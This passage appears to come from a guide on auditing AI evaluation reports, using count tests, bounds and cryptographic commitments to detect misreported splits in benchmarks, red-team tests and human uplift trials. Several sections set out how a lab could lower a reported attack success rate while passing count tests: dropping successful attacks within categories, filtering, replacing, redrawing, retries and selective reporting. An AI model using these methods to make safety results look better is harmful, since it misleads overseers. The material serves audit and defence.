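The chance that a flag points to a real problem depends on how common such problems are. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 reported splits, 20 of which the labs misdescribed. At a threshold of 0.0005, the test might catch 12 of the 20 (60%), and it would also flag about 0.5 of the 980 sound splits (0.05%). At a threshold of 0.05, it might catch 17 of the misdescribed splits (85%), but it would also flag 49 of the sound ones (5%).

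| Threshold | Power | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 60% | 12 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 17 | 49 | 26% |

The looser threshold finds five more misdescribed splits but also raises about 48 more false flags. A p-value between the two thresholds therefore has only about a 9% chance of indicating a real problem, which justifies a polite question at most. The 96% is an average over all the flags at the strict threshold, including some with very small p-values, so a result just below that threshold, like the invented lab's 0.0004, deserves less confidence.

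Nobody knows how often AI labs misdescribe their splits. If only two splits in 1,000 were misdescribed, about 71% of the flags at the strict threshold would be correct. If 200 in 1,000 were, about 81% of the flags would be correct even at the loose threshold. The rate can be very high, since more than half of the surgical trials reported as using simple randomisation had probably used another method.

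The calculation also assumes that the auditor never misreads a design. If they misread ten of the sound splits badly enough to trigger the test, false flags at the strict threshold rise from about 0.5 to 10.5, and the share of correct flags falls from 96% to 53%. The auditor's mistakes can easily outnumber the false alarms that chance produces at a strict threshold, which is why rechecking the design comes first.

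A lab can misdescribe a split without intending to deceive. The description may be loose, a script may have failed, or the person who wrote the report may not have known how a colleague drew the sample. Suppose one of the 20 misdescribed splits was deliberate and the test was as likely to catch it as any other. Then a split flagged at the strict threshold would have a 96% chance of being misdescribed and about a 5% chance of being deliberately misdescribed. The second figure is probably too high, since someone who sets out to mislead can take care to get the counts right.

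### The missing tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Three organisations have disclosed that they left out some of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives a score of 74.9% on 477 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, which Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* describes as the tasks compatible with the company's infrastructure. Epoch AI uses 484 in its own evaluations. Its *SWE-bench Verified* says the other 16 don't run reliably on Epoch's systems, typically because their tests need network access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating, or because a project's version conflicts with the software the task specifies.

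No p-value applies to any of these numbers, because an evaluation on the full set should have exactly 500 results. The stated frame is 500 tasks, and SWE-bench's website gives the same figure. The gaps of 23, 11 and 16 are certain, and the organisations disclosed them. The missing tasks are also not a random sample, because whether a task runs depends on the task and the machine.

OpenAI names all 23 of its missing tasks. Seven come from the plotting library Matplotlib, four from the documentation tool Sphinx, and the rest from six other projects. An auditor would expect clusters like these from broken environments, since tasks from one project tend to need the same older software.

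The exclusion rule is less clear than the list. OpenAI writes in one place that the problems "could not run" on its infrastructure, and in another that their solutions "did not reliably pass" there. The second phrase presumably refers to the official solutions, in which case OpenAI could have applied the rule before running any model. If it refers to the model's solutions, OpenAI would have selected problems based on the outcome, and the score would be worthless. The first reading is much more likely, especially as OpenAI gives one list for all the models in its table, but an auditor could reasonably ask which solutions OpenAI meant.

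The three scores also come from three different tests. The organisations would have at least 450 tasks in common even if none of the missing tasks overlapped, so a developer that published results task by task would let readers compare models on the same set.

These subsets are no longer used. Epoch notes that later Anthropic releases fixed the problems and used all 500 tasks. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on the full set, averaged over five trials. A model with that score fails only about 25 tasks, so leaving out 23 could hide nearly all of its failures. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing SWE-Bench Pro as well.

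In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI published the results of these two audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate any model's score. For GPT-5, by contrast, anyone with a working environment could run the 23 tasks on OpenAI's list. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset.

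### Best-case and worst-case bounds

An auditor who knows how many items are missing can calculate how much they could matter. Counting every missing item as a failure gives the lowest possible score on the full set, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. If a model scores $s$ on $k$ of $N$ items, its score on all of them lies between

$$\frac{sk}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{sk + (N-k)}{N}$$

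For GPT-5, 74.9% of 477 is about 357.3 tasks. (The fraction suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs, since 357 successes would round to 74.8% and 358 to 75.1%.) Its score on all 500 tasks would therefore be between 71.5%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 76.1%, if it solved them all. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Paper Notes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* attributes to Anthropic a score of 63.7% on 489 tasks, which gives a range of 62.3% to 64.5%. The width of each range equals the percentage of tasks that are missing, 4.6% for GPT-5 and 2.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

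The bounds are enough to rank some models. OpenAI gives its earlier model o3 a score of 69.1%, apparently on the same 477 tasks, so o3's range is 65.9% to 70.5%. GPT-5 would still rank higher even if o3 solved all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 solved none. A rival that scored 74% on all 500 tasks would fall inside GPT-5's range, so an auditor could not tell which of the two would score higher on the full set.

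Other evidence can show where in the range the true score probably lies. Epoch calculates that its 16 missing tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but at least one model had solved 11 of them on the benchmark's official leaderboard. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% there on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16, so it must have solved about ten of them, a rate close to its success rate on the rest. That suggests Epoch's missing tasks are about as hard as the others, though OpenAI's 23 may not be.

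Bounds can settle a safety question if the reported figure is far enough from the level that matters. Missing items can't move a score by more than their share of the test, so if 5% of the items are missing and the figure is 8 points below a limit, the full score is also below the limit. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the cautious assumption is that the model would have succeeded at every missing task. If a model solves 20% of 90 tasks and ten others wouldn't run, its score on all 100 is at most 28%, still below a 50% danger line.

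Attack success rates are often close to zero, so a few missing items can multiply them. The invented lab drew 1,050 prompts and scored 1,000. If 20 of the scored answers were unsafe, the published rate is 2%. The rate for all 1,050 would be 1.9% if every missing item were safe and 6.7% if every one were unsafe, so a lab that had promised to hold back any model above 10% could still release this one. But 44 of the 50 missing items were biological weapons prompts, out of 104 drawn. If one of the 60 scored answers in that category was unsafe, the rate there lies somewhere between 1% and 43%, which is too wide a range to support a conclusion. The remedy is to recover the missing data. Grading the 43 answers that the automatic grader couldn't score would leave only one prompt in the category unaccounted for and narrow the range to about one percentage point.

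An auditor can learn little from the bounds when most of the data is missing. Only two of Gemma-4's answers could be parsed, so the bounds on its score run from 0.2% to 100%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with a standard prompt and a better way of reading the answers, the model scored 70.9%.

Bounds are harder to apply to a split between two groups, because the auditor has to guess how many items are missing. *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example with 10,000 users in one group and 9,000 in the other, where 900 of the 9,000 bought something. If 1,000 users are missing from the smaller group, its true purchase rate is between 9% and 19%. But random assignment could have put 10,300 users in that group, in which case 1,300 are missing and the range is wider. According to the page, such bounds are often too wide to show whether the treatment had any effect.

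The bounds also leave out sampling error, which matters if the tasks are meant to represent a wider class of work. Adding a 95% margin of error at each end would widen GPT-5's range to roughly 67.5% to 80%.

### What a match supports

If a table passes, the auditor can conclude that its counts fit the stated design. In the example of 1,000 splits, about 988 would pass at the strict threshold, and eight of those would be misdescribed. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a split is misdescribed from 2% to about 0.8%.

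An auditor can't tell from a pass which items the lab kept within a group, because the test counts the mildest prompts in a category the same as any others.

A complete count also doesn't mean that the scoring worked. If a grader marks unreadable answers wrong instead of dropping them, it leaves no gap in the counts. An early version of the code that Li and colleagues audited could read only 44% of one model's answers to a test of truthfulness, and it marked the rest incorrect. Berriche and colleagues report a benchmark that limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), while the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring code searched the error messages for answer letters, found a few by accident, and gave the model 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. These faults made the models look worse, but a grader in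 a red-teaming test might well treat an empty reply as harmless, and then the same fault would make a model look safer.

The number of trials can be right even when the wrong model did some of the work. Fable 5's safeguards, like those of Fable 5.1, pass some requests to an older fallback model, which for Fable 5 is Claude Opus 4.8. According to Digital Applied, this happened partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. R&D World (2026) lists scores of 84.3 for Fable 5 and 88.0 for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate on another benchmark, ProgramBench, at 100%. The trial count would look normal on both benchmarks.

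Li and colleagues observe that readers can't tell from published numbers whether an audit found no problem or looked in the wrong place. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore state which grouping they tested and the test's power. For a table like the invented lab's, the report might read: "The counts by harm category fit a random draw from the pool. The test had about a 60% chance of detecting a fall in the share of biological weapons prompts from 10% to 6%. We did not examine which prompts the lab chose within each category."

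## Selection that leaves the counts unchanged

The choice of prompts within each category, which a count test doesn't cover, can greatly change a lab's attack success rate.

Suppose a lab runs its model on 1,200 adversarial prompts, 300 in each of four harm categories. Attacks succeed on 30 prompts in each category, so the attack success rate is 10%. The lab then drops 50 prompts from each category, including 25 of the 30 successful attacks.

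| In each category | Before | Dropped | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Failed attacks | 270 | 25 | 245 |
| All prompts | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 50% | 2% |

The published table has 250 prompts in every category and a rate of 2%. If the lab said it would fill a quota of 250 per category, these equal counts are expected. If it claimed to have drawn 1,000 of the 1,200 prompts at random, four counts of exactly 250 would be suspicious, because they occur in only about one in 2,100 random draws. But the lab could avoid suspicion by dropping 47 prompts from one category and 53 from another.

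### The size of the error and why the test misses it

Write $S=1$ for an item the lab keeps and $S=0$ for one it drops, and let $Y$ be the outcome, here 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The true rate is the average of $Y$ over all the items. The reported rate is the share of all items that the lab kept and that were successful attacks, divided by the share that it kept. Subtracting one from the other gives

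$$\frac{E[SY]}{P(S=1)} - E[Y] = \frac{E[SY]-P(S=1)\,E[Y]}{P(S=1)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y)}{P(S=1)}$$

The covariance on the right is negative if the lab tends to drop successful attacks and positive if it tends to keep them. In the example, the lab kept 20 successful attacks out of 1,200 items, so $E[SY]$ is 1/60. It kept five sixths of the items, so the covariance is 1/60 − 5/6 × 1/10, or −1/15. Dividing by 5/6 gives −0.08, which is the drop from 10% to 2%.

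In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derives the same identity for survey averages and calls it a trivial variation of an older one, citing Hartley and Ross (1954). The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the lab chose its items.

A count test uses only the number of kept items in each stratum. If stratum $g$ holds a share $\pi_g$ of the frame and the lab keeps items at the same average rate $c$ in every stratum, the expected share of kept items from stratum $g$ is $\pi_g c / c = \pi_g$. Every expected count therefore matches the design, however the lab chose items within the strata.

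The test could still raise extra alarms if the counts varied more than the design allows, but they don't if the lab decides on each item separately. Let $p_i$ be the chance that it keeps item $i$. In a stratum of $N_g$ items, the variance of the count is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = N_g c - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; N_g c(1-c)$$

because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The right-hand side is the variance when every item has the same chance $c$, which is the honest design. If the lab in the example kept each successful attack with probability 1/6 and each failed one with probability 245/270, the variance of a category count would be about 27, compared with 42 under the honest design. In large samples, a count test at the 0.0005 threshold would therefore flag this lab at most 0.05% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. (A lab that dropped prompts in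 whole batches could produce more variable counts, and the test might then catch it.)

It helps to split the covariance in two. With $G$ for the stratum an item belongs to,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y\mid G)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(P(S=1\mid G),\,E[Y\mid G]\big)$$

The second-to-last term comes from selection within strata, which leaves the counts unchanged. The last term comes from keeping some strata at higher rates than others, which changes the counts. In the example, the whole −1/15 comes from selection within strata.

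Finer strata can therefore expose selection if some of the differences within the original strata become differences between the finer ones. Suppose 60 of the 300 prompts in each category use role play to trick the model, and 27 of the 30 successful attacks are among them. If the lab's cuts include 23 successful and 3 failed role-play attacks per category, 136 role-play prompts remain across all categories. A random draw of 1,000 prompts would contain 200 on average, so the sample falls short by more than 12 standard deviations. But the auditor needs role-play counts for both the frame and the sample, and a lab that also balanced its cuts by this label would still pass.

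More data doesn't solve the problem. Meng rewrites the error as

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $S$ and $Y$, $f$ is the share of items kept, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Survey data on the 2016 US election suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. That tiny correlation would make a survey of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

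If 1% of a lab's 2 million conversations are unsafe and the lab keeps a sample of 20,000, the same correlation of −0.005 would halve the reported unsafe rate to about 0.5%. The counts by language could still match perfectly.

### Filtering, replacing and redrawing

A lab can select prompts before it draws any. Suppose attacks succeed on 5,000 of the 50,000 prompts in the pool from the earlier examples. The lab runs its model on the whole pool, removes 4,000 of those 5,000 as "ambiguous", and draws 1,000 at random from the remaining 46,000. The expected attack success rate falls from 10% to 2.2%. Because the draw was random, a test against the totals for the 46,000 will pass.

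An auditor who has the totals for the original 50,000 prompts can see that 4,000 are missing. If the lab removed the same share of every category, the category shares will still match. Finer strata would expose the filter if the removed prompts shared a label, but only if the auditor compares the sample with the original pool, since the sample matches the filtered pool on every label. Filters can also make a test harder. For example, Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark contains attacks that worked well against several models.

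Replacing prompts after the draw has a similar effect. A lab draws 1,000 prompts, finds that attacks succeed on 100, and swaps each of those for a fresh random prompt from the same category. Attacks succeed on about 10 of the replacements, so the success rate falls from 10% to about 1%. Because each swap stays within a category, the category counts and the p-value are the same as in the original honest draw.

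Labs have good reasons to replace some prompts, such as duplicates or tasks with broken software. Replacement becomes a problem when it depends on how the model performed. Testing the counts in finer strata would reveal this if the removed prompts shared a label, such as role play, that most of their replacements lacked. The test would miss it if every replacement had the same published labels as the prompt it replaced.

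The lab can also redraw the whole sample until it likes the result. Suppose it draws 100 prompts from a large pool with a true attack success rate of 10%, repeats this 20 times, and reports the lowest rate. By an exact binomial calculation, the reported rate would be 4.8% on average. Developers on Chatbot Arena could benefit from luck in much the same way by privately testing many versions of a model.

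Unlike in the traffic example, larger samples reduce the bias from redrawing, because that bias comes only from chance variation between draws. With 1,000 prompts per draw, the lowest rate in 20 draws averages about 8.3%.

Each of the 20 samples was drawn at random. If attacks are equally likely to succeed in every category, the chosen sample's category counts have the same distribution as those of any other draw. If the success rate is 3% in half the pool and 17% in the other half, the chosen sample has on average about 48 prompts from the harder half, where 50 would be expected. Finer strata make the selection only slightly easier to detect. Even with a label that perfectly predicted which attacks succeed, the chosen sample would typically contain about 5 prompts labeled as successes instead of 10. The p-value would be about 0.1, because a single random draw is as extreme as the best of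 20 about one time in 20.

### Tasks that developers withheld from an experiment

Selection before random assignment can bias a comparison even if the assignment is flawless. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described a clear case in an update on its experiment testing whether AI tools speed up programmers.

The experiment began in August 2025 and has data on 57 experienced open-source developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose their own tasks. They submitted a description of each one in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. The developers recorded how long each task took.

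When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR gives no figure for the share of tasks withheld. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour in its previous study to $50, which it thinks made the selection worse.

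On the tasks they did submit, the 10 developers who had also been in the previous study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In the previous study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than the new estimates but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reached a speed-up of about 20% by deliberately choosing values that favoured a high one, and doesn't present that figure as a best guess.

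An invented example shows how withholding tasks lowers the estimate. Suppose AI saves 60% of the time on 300 tasks and 5% on another 700, all of equal length. The average saving is 21.5%. If developers withhold 200 of the 300 tasks that suit AI best, the average over the remaining 800 falls to about 12%. A coin toss still assigns about 400 of those tasks to each condition.

Counts of the submitted tasks cannot reveal whether developers under-submitted certain kinds of task, however finely an auditor divides them, because random assignment balances only the tasks that developers submit. To check for this, the auditor would need a list of the tasks that developers could have submitted. An open-source project's public list of issues might supply part of it.

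Red teams could have the same problem. If attackers choose which ideas to submit before the lab assigns them to an old or a new model, they may save their best ones for a competition with prize money. The split would be fair, but both models would face weaker attacks than they would in real use.

Some of METR's developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This selection happens after assignment, so it can change the counts, but the auditor has to compare completion rates to detect it reliably. Suppose METR had assigned 400 tasks to each condition and developers had finished 380 with AI and 320 without. Testing 380 and 320 against an even split gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would pass at any of the usual thresholds for count tests. Comparing the completion rates, 95% and 80%, gives a p-value below one in a billion. The second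 test is much stronger because it uses the known number of assigned tasks, so it doesn't have to allow for chance differences in how many tasks each condition received.

In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant worked on the same task and used one of two AI models. Participants therefore couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without AI. People could still decline to take part.

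### Equal losses in human uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a hazardous task, usually by comparing people who can use the model with people who have only the internet. Developers and governments use these trials to judge whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build. The trials are often long, so some participants drop out. If both groups lose the same number of people, the group sizes show no sign of a problem, even though the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

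*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports group sizes at both assignment and analysis. The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use AI models as well. A secondary analysis covered only the people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 64 in each group. Neither the 76 to 77 split nor the 64 to 64 split would fail a sample ratio mismatch test.

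The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved. Of the five tasks, growing cells came closest to a significant difference. The table shows how many people succeeded, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Participants | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assigned | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points |
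| Attended at least 35 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points |
| Left out | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | −1.3 points |

The people left out had done badly in both groups, so removing them raised the success rate by about 7 points with the internet alone and 11 points with AI. The p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025, below the conventional threshold of 0.05, while the group sizes went from almost equal to exactly equal.

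Hong and colleagues properly reported both analyses and based their main conclusions on all 153 people. An independent committee that didn't know who was in which group decided who had met the attendance rule. But a reader who saw only the second analysis would have found a perfectly balanced trial and a stronger result.

Economists have studied this problem in field experiments, where people often drop out before the final survey. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2022) shows that the most common test for this bias, which compares the groups' dropout rates, doesn't in general establish that the groups can be soundly compared. Similar dropout rates also seem to be common, judging by the title of a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog about the same research, *Attrition rates typically aren't that different for the control group*.

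Equal losses can distort a comparison more if they have different causes in each group. Suppose a red-team split gives an old and a new model 1,000 conversations each, and attacks succeed in 100 conversations with each model. The lab loses 50 of the old model's conversations, all failed attacks, because of a connection fault. It also loses 50 of the new model's, all successful attacks, because the most detailed unsafe answers exceed a length limit. Both counts are now 950, but the attack success rates are 10.5% for the old model and 5.3% for the new one, so the new model seems twice as safe. Comparing counts within finer strata might expose this if the auditor had a label that was fixed before the model replied, such as the length of the attacker's first message, and was related to the losses.

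Amazon's uplift trial provides less to check. In the trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored them. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Another had only the day without the model, and a third had the model from the start. More than 2,000 people registered, and the paper reports 527 "usable" participants but not how many people were assigned to each group. Incomplete plans are probably worse than average, so if the researchers treated them as unusable, they may have selected on the outcome.

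The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 178, 178 and 175, for a total of 531. The four extra could be people who took part in two domains, or an error. Everyone counted in the two-day group has a plan from the second day, so either nobody missed that day or the table leaves out those who did.

The groups are least even in the radiological part, at 43, 42 and 35 people, and that was the only part in which the trial found the model materially helpful. An equal random split of 120 people would be at least this uneven about 62% of the time, so the counts alone are unremarkable. But if each group had started with 45 people, the group that had the model from the start would have lost ten, and the result could depend on who they were. The number of people assigned to each group would show whether anyone is missing from these counts.

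Very small trials are even more fragile. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 10 people used a pre-launch version of the AI model Beam, and 10 used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. One Beam user and two Kimi users scored above zero. According to the report, the result isn't statistically significant. Replacing one Kimi user could erase the difference in how many people scored above zero, while leaving 10 people in each group.

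Groups can also be equal in size without randomisation. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people defending a simulated computer network, recruited 83 online workers, dropped three who didn't finish, and analysed 40 in each of two games. The workers chose their game by accepting one of two job listings, each with a fixed number of places, so the groups were almost certain to be equal. The researchers acknowledge that this self-selection could have affected the results.

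In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI, and worked next on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks. Both rules are sensible ways to spread the work, but they force the counts towards balance, so equal counts are weak evidence that the comparison was fair.

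### Choices that leave every item in place

A lab can get a better result without dropping any items by rerunning each prompt whose first answer is unsafe and keeping the second answer. If every prompt has an independent 10% chance of an unsafe answer on each run, a single retry reduces the reported rate to 1%, but if the same 10% of prompts produce unsafe answers every time, retries don't change it. Real prompts are probably somewhere in between.

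The choice of grader also affects the measured rate of unsafe answers. A grader that catches 80% of unsafe answers will measure a true rate of 10% as 8%. If the lab counts an answer as unsafe only when two such graders agree, and their mistakes are independent, the measured rate falls to 6.4%.

The same goes for settings such as the system prompt, the length limit on answers and the score that counts as a success. Hong and colleagues lowered their threshold for success, the amount of virus participants had to produce, to one fifth of the original because they had supplied too little material for the original to be practical. They made the change after the study but before they knew which participants had used AI, and they disclosed it. If a team tried several thresholds after seeing the results and reported the most convenient one, the group sizes would not change.

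Finer strata can't expose any of these choices, because no stratum is missing any items. The number of runs might reveal retries, for example if there were 1,100 runs for 1,000 prompts, but many labs run each prompt several times anyway.

A lab can also leave out an entire evaluation. Suppose it runs ten, with attack success rates spaced evenly from 2% to 20%. The average is 11%, but if the lab publishes only the five lowest, the published average is 6%. All five published tables can pass every count test at every level of detail, and the auditor has no counts to test for the other five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even registering a study in advance is weak protection against selective reporting if the researchers don't disclose the outcomes.

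Finally, someone could make the numbers up. Someone who invents counts by hand may well make them too even, or produce rows that don't add up, like the trial with 47 people classified by smoking but only 43 participants. A few lines of code would avoid both mistakes by drawing the counts at random from the distribution that the stated design implies. The test would then flag the invented table exactly as often as a real one. An auditor who asked for a breakdown by finer strata would catch someone who had planned only the main table and had to improvise the rest, but not someone who had simulated the whole list of items with every label.

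### Why accidents are easier to catch

Most of these cases require someone to keep the proportions right, or a coincidence. Accidental faults often change the counts because they tend to depend on factors such as an answer's length or language, or the software that ran the task, which are rarely spread evenly across the strata or groups.

*How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in which notifications seemed to change how fast the app ran, although they should have had no effect on speed. The notifications had changed the share of people who opened the app, and Snap can measure speed only for people who open it. To find out how often ordinary changes to the app cause this problem, the team compared the share of users in each group who had any data for each of 11 performance measures. In more than 20% of 61 experiments,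 most of the measures failed this check. The team had picked experiments that changed how many days people used the app, so the failure rate would be lower among experiments in general. Nobody at Snap was trying to bias these results, but the team could still detect the problem from the counts.

MSN's bot filter was another accident of this kind, and technical failures can have the same effect. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends testing the counts when the software assigns users, when their devices activate the experiment, and when the users reach the changed feature. A mismatch that first appears at activation may mean a settings file is too large to download reliably, and one that first appears at the changed feature may mean the change has made the app slower.

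This evidence comes from companies with very many users, and an auditor with a few hundred prompts would miss many of the same faults. Some faults also don't change the counts, such as a grader that marks empty replies as safe. But the argument also applies to people who select prompts deliberately and don't think about the counts.

For example, suppose the 120 successful attacks at the lab with 1,200 prompts were spread unevenly across the four categories, with 60, 30, 20 and 10 in each, and an employee dropped 100 of them and 100 failed attacks without looking at the categories. The attack success rate would again fall from 10% to 2%. If the cuts took about the same share of successful attacks from each category, and likewise of failed ones, the remaining counts would be about 228, 250, 257 and 265. Tested as a random draw of 1,000 from 1,200, these counts give a corrected chi-square statistic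 of about 18.2 and a p-value of about 0.0004, so they would fail even at Microsoft's threshold.

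## Checks that can find what the counts miss

An auditor needs evidence about individual items to find selection within a category, and a published table doesn't contain that evidence. The lab has to help, for example by fixing its list of items before the draw, giving access to its records or logging every run.

### Fixing the frame before the draw

A lab can redraw its sample until it likes the result only if it controls the randomness. It gives up that control if it fixes the frame and the selection code first, then takes the random seed (the number that determines what the code picks) from a public source.

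The lab fixes the frame without publishing it by using a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The lab can therefore publish a prompt's hash and keep the prompt secret. If it later shows the prompt to an auditor, the auditor hashes it and checks that the result matches the published hash.

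Someone who guessed the wording of a prompt could confirm the guess by hashing it, so the lab adds a long random string, called a salt, to each prompt before hashing it. The resulting hash is a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can later open it to show different contents.

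For the invented lab with a pool of 50,000 prompts, the procedure would be:

1. The lab lists the salted hashes of all 50,000 prompts in a fixed order, with their categories, and adds the hash of the code that will draw 1,000 of them.
2. It registers the list with outside parties, who record the time.
3. It waits for a public random value that nobody could have known when it registered the list.
4. The code uses that value as its seed and picks the 1,000 prompts.
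5. The lab reports what happened to all 1,000, and an auditor repeats the draw to check that they are the right ones.

The code has to be on the list because a lab that already knew the seed could try different versions and keep the one that picked the easiest prompts.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, built a system on this pattern for organisations that keep a test set private but want to show outsiders a random sample of it. The system gets its random value from drand, a network of computers that jointly publish a new one every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the value unless a large enough group of the network's operators collude. The system uses a value that appears three to six seconds after the data holder signs the list. Several independent servers record when the list arrived, and the auditor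 needs only one of the servers it relies on to be honest. Committing to 100,000 items took a laptop 0.2 seconds, but the team has tested the system only on local machines. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a related protocol that uses a blockchain to check the scores companies report.

A lab could still register several commitments to the same prompts, each in a different order, and show only the one with the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, ten of them flawed, and a sample of 100. A single draw misses all ten flawed items 35% of the time, but someone with five hidden attempts gets at least one clean draw 88% of the time. To prevent this, the auditor and the data holder agree on a name for the commitment in advance, and the servers refuse a second list under that name. The auditor also checks directly what the servers hold, because a data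 holder who disliked a draw could otherwise claim that a server had failed and start again.

A lab can still filter the sampling frame before committing to it. A lab that removed 4,000 of the 5,000 prompts on which attacks succeed, then committed to the remaining 46,000, would pass every step. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a committed list can't show that the list is complete.

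If a lab commits to the 50,000 prompts before it trains the model, it can't filter them on that model's results. It can still filter on the results of older models, but those are a less reliable guide to how the new model will do. The disadvantage is that the lab may find broken prompts after it commits, and it would then have to list each one it removed and give a reason.

### Letting the auditor pick the records

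An auditor can also draw their own sample from the committed frame and ask for the full record of each item, meaning the prompt, the model's answer and the grade. Suppose the lab with 1,200 adversarial prompts committed to all of them and reported a single percentage for the whole set, but really left out 200. If the auditor asks for 17 random records, the chance that none of them is missing is

$$\binom{1000}{17}\Big/\binom{1200}{17} \approx 0.044$$

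The auditor therefore finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. This chance depends much more on the share of prompts missing than on the size of the frame. Checking 17 records would work almost as well if 2,000 of 12,000 prompts were missing. If the lab had left out only the 12 most embarrassing prompts, the auditor would find a gap about 16% of the time with 17 records and would need about 260 to reach 95%.

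A missing record may have an innocent cause, such as a task that timed out, but the auditor should still count it as a gap until the lab explains it. Otherwise, a lab could withhold its worst records. In the system Karamuk and colleagues designed, a selected item fails the audit if the data holder doesn't reveal it.

Once the lab learns which records the auditor wants, it could also cheat by running a prompt that has no recorded answer until it gets a safe one, then handing that over as the original. To prevent this, the lab should commit to hashes of the answers and grades, as well as the prompts, before the auditor chooses which records to check. If the lab had committed to a placeholder for a missing answer, it couldn't later swap in a real one, because the hashes wouldn't match.

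If the auditor makes the draw privately, everyone else has to trust that the auditor and the lab didn't agree on it. A public random value removes the need for that trust, since anyone can repeat the draw.

### Comparing the omitted items with the rest

If the lab discloses that it used only 1,000 of the 1,200 prompts, chosen at random, the missing records don't prove that the selection was biased. The auditor then has to check whether the 200 omitted prompts resemble the others. The lab may have no trustworthy results for them, so the auditor can measure their difficulty with a different model, such as one with public weights.

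In the earlier example, attacks on the lab's model succeeded on 20 of the 1,000 kept prompts and 100 of the 200 omitted ones. Suppose prompts that succeeded against the lab's model also succeed against the auditor's model 30% of the time, and the others succeed 10% of the time. The auditor would then find about 104 successes among the kept prompts (10.4%) and 40 among the omitted ones (20%). If the lab had omitted prompts at random, about 24 of those 144 successes should be in the omitted group, with a standard deviation of about 4.2. Finding 40 has a p-value of about 0.0001.

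This is a count test that uses another model's results as the labels. Even if the lab balances its subsets by harm category, it can't easily balance them by labels that the auditor creates later with a model of their choice.

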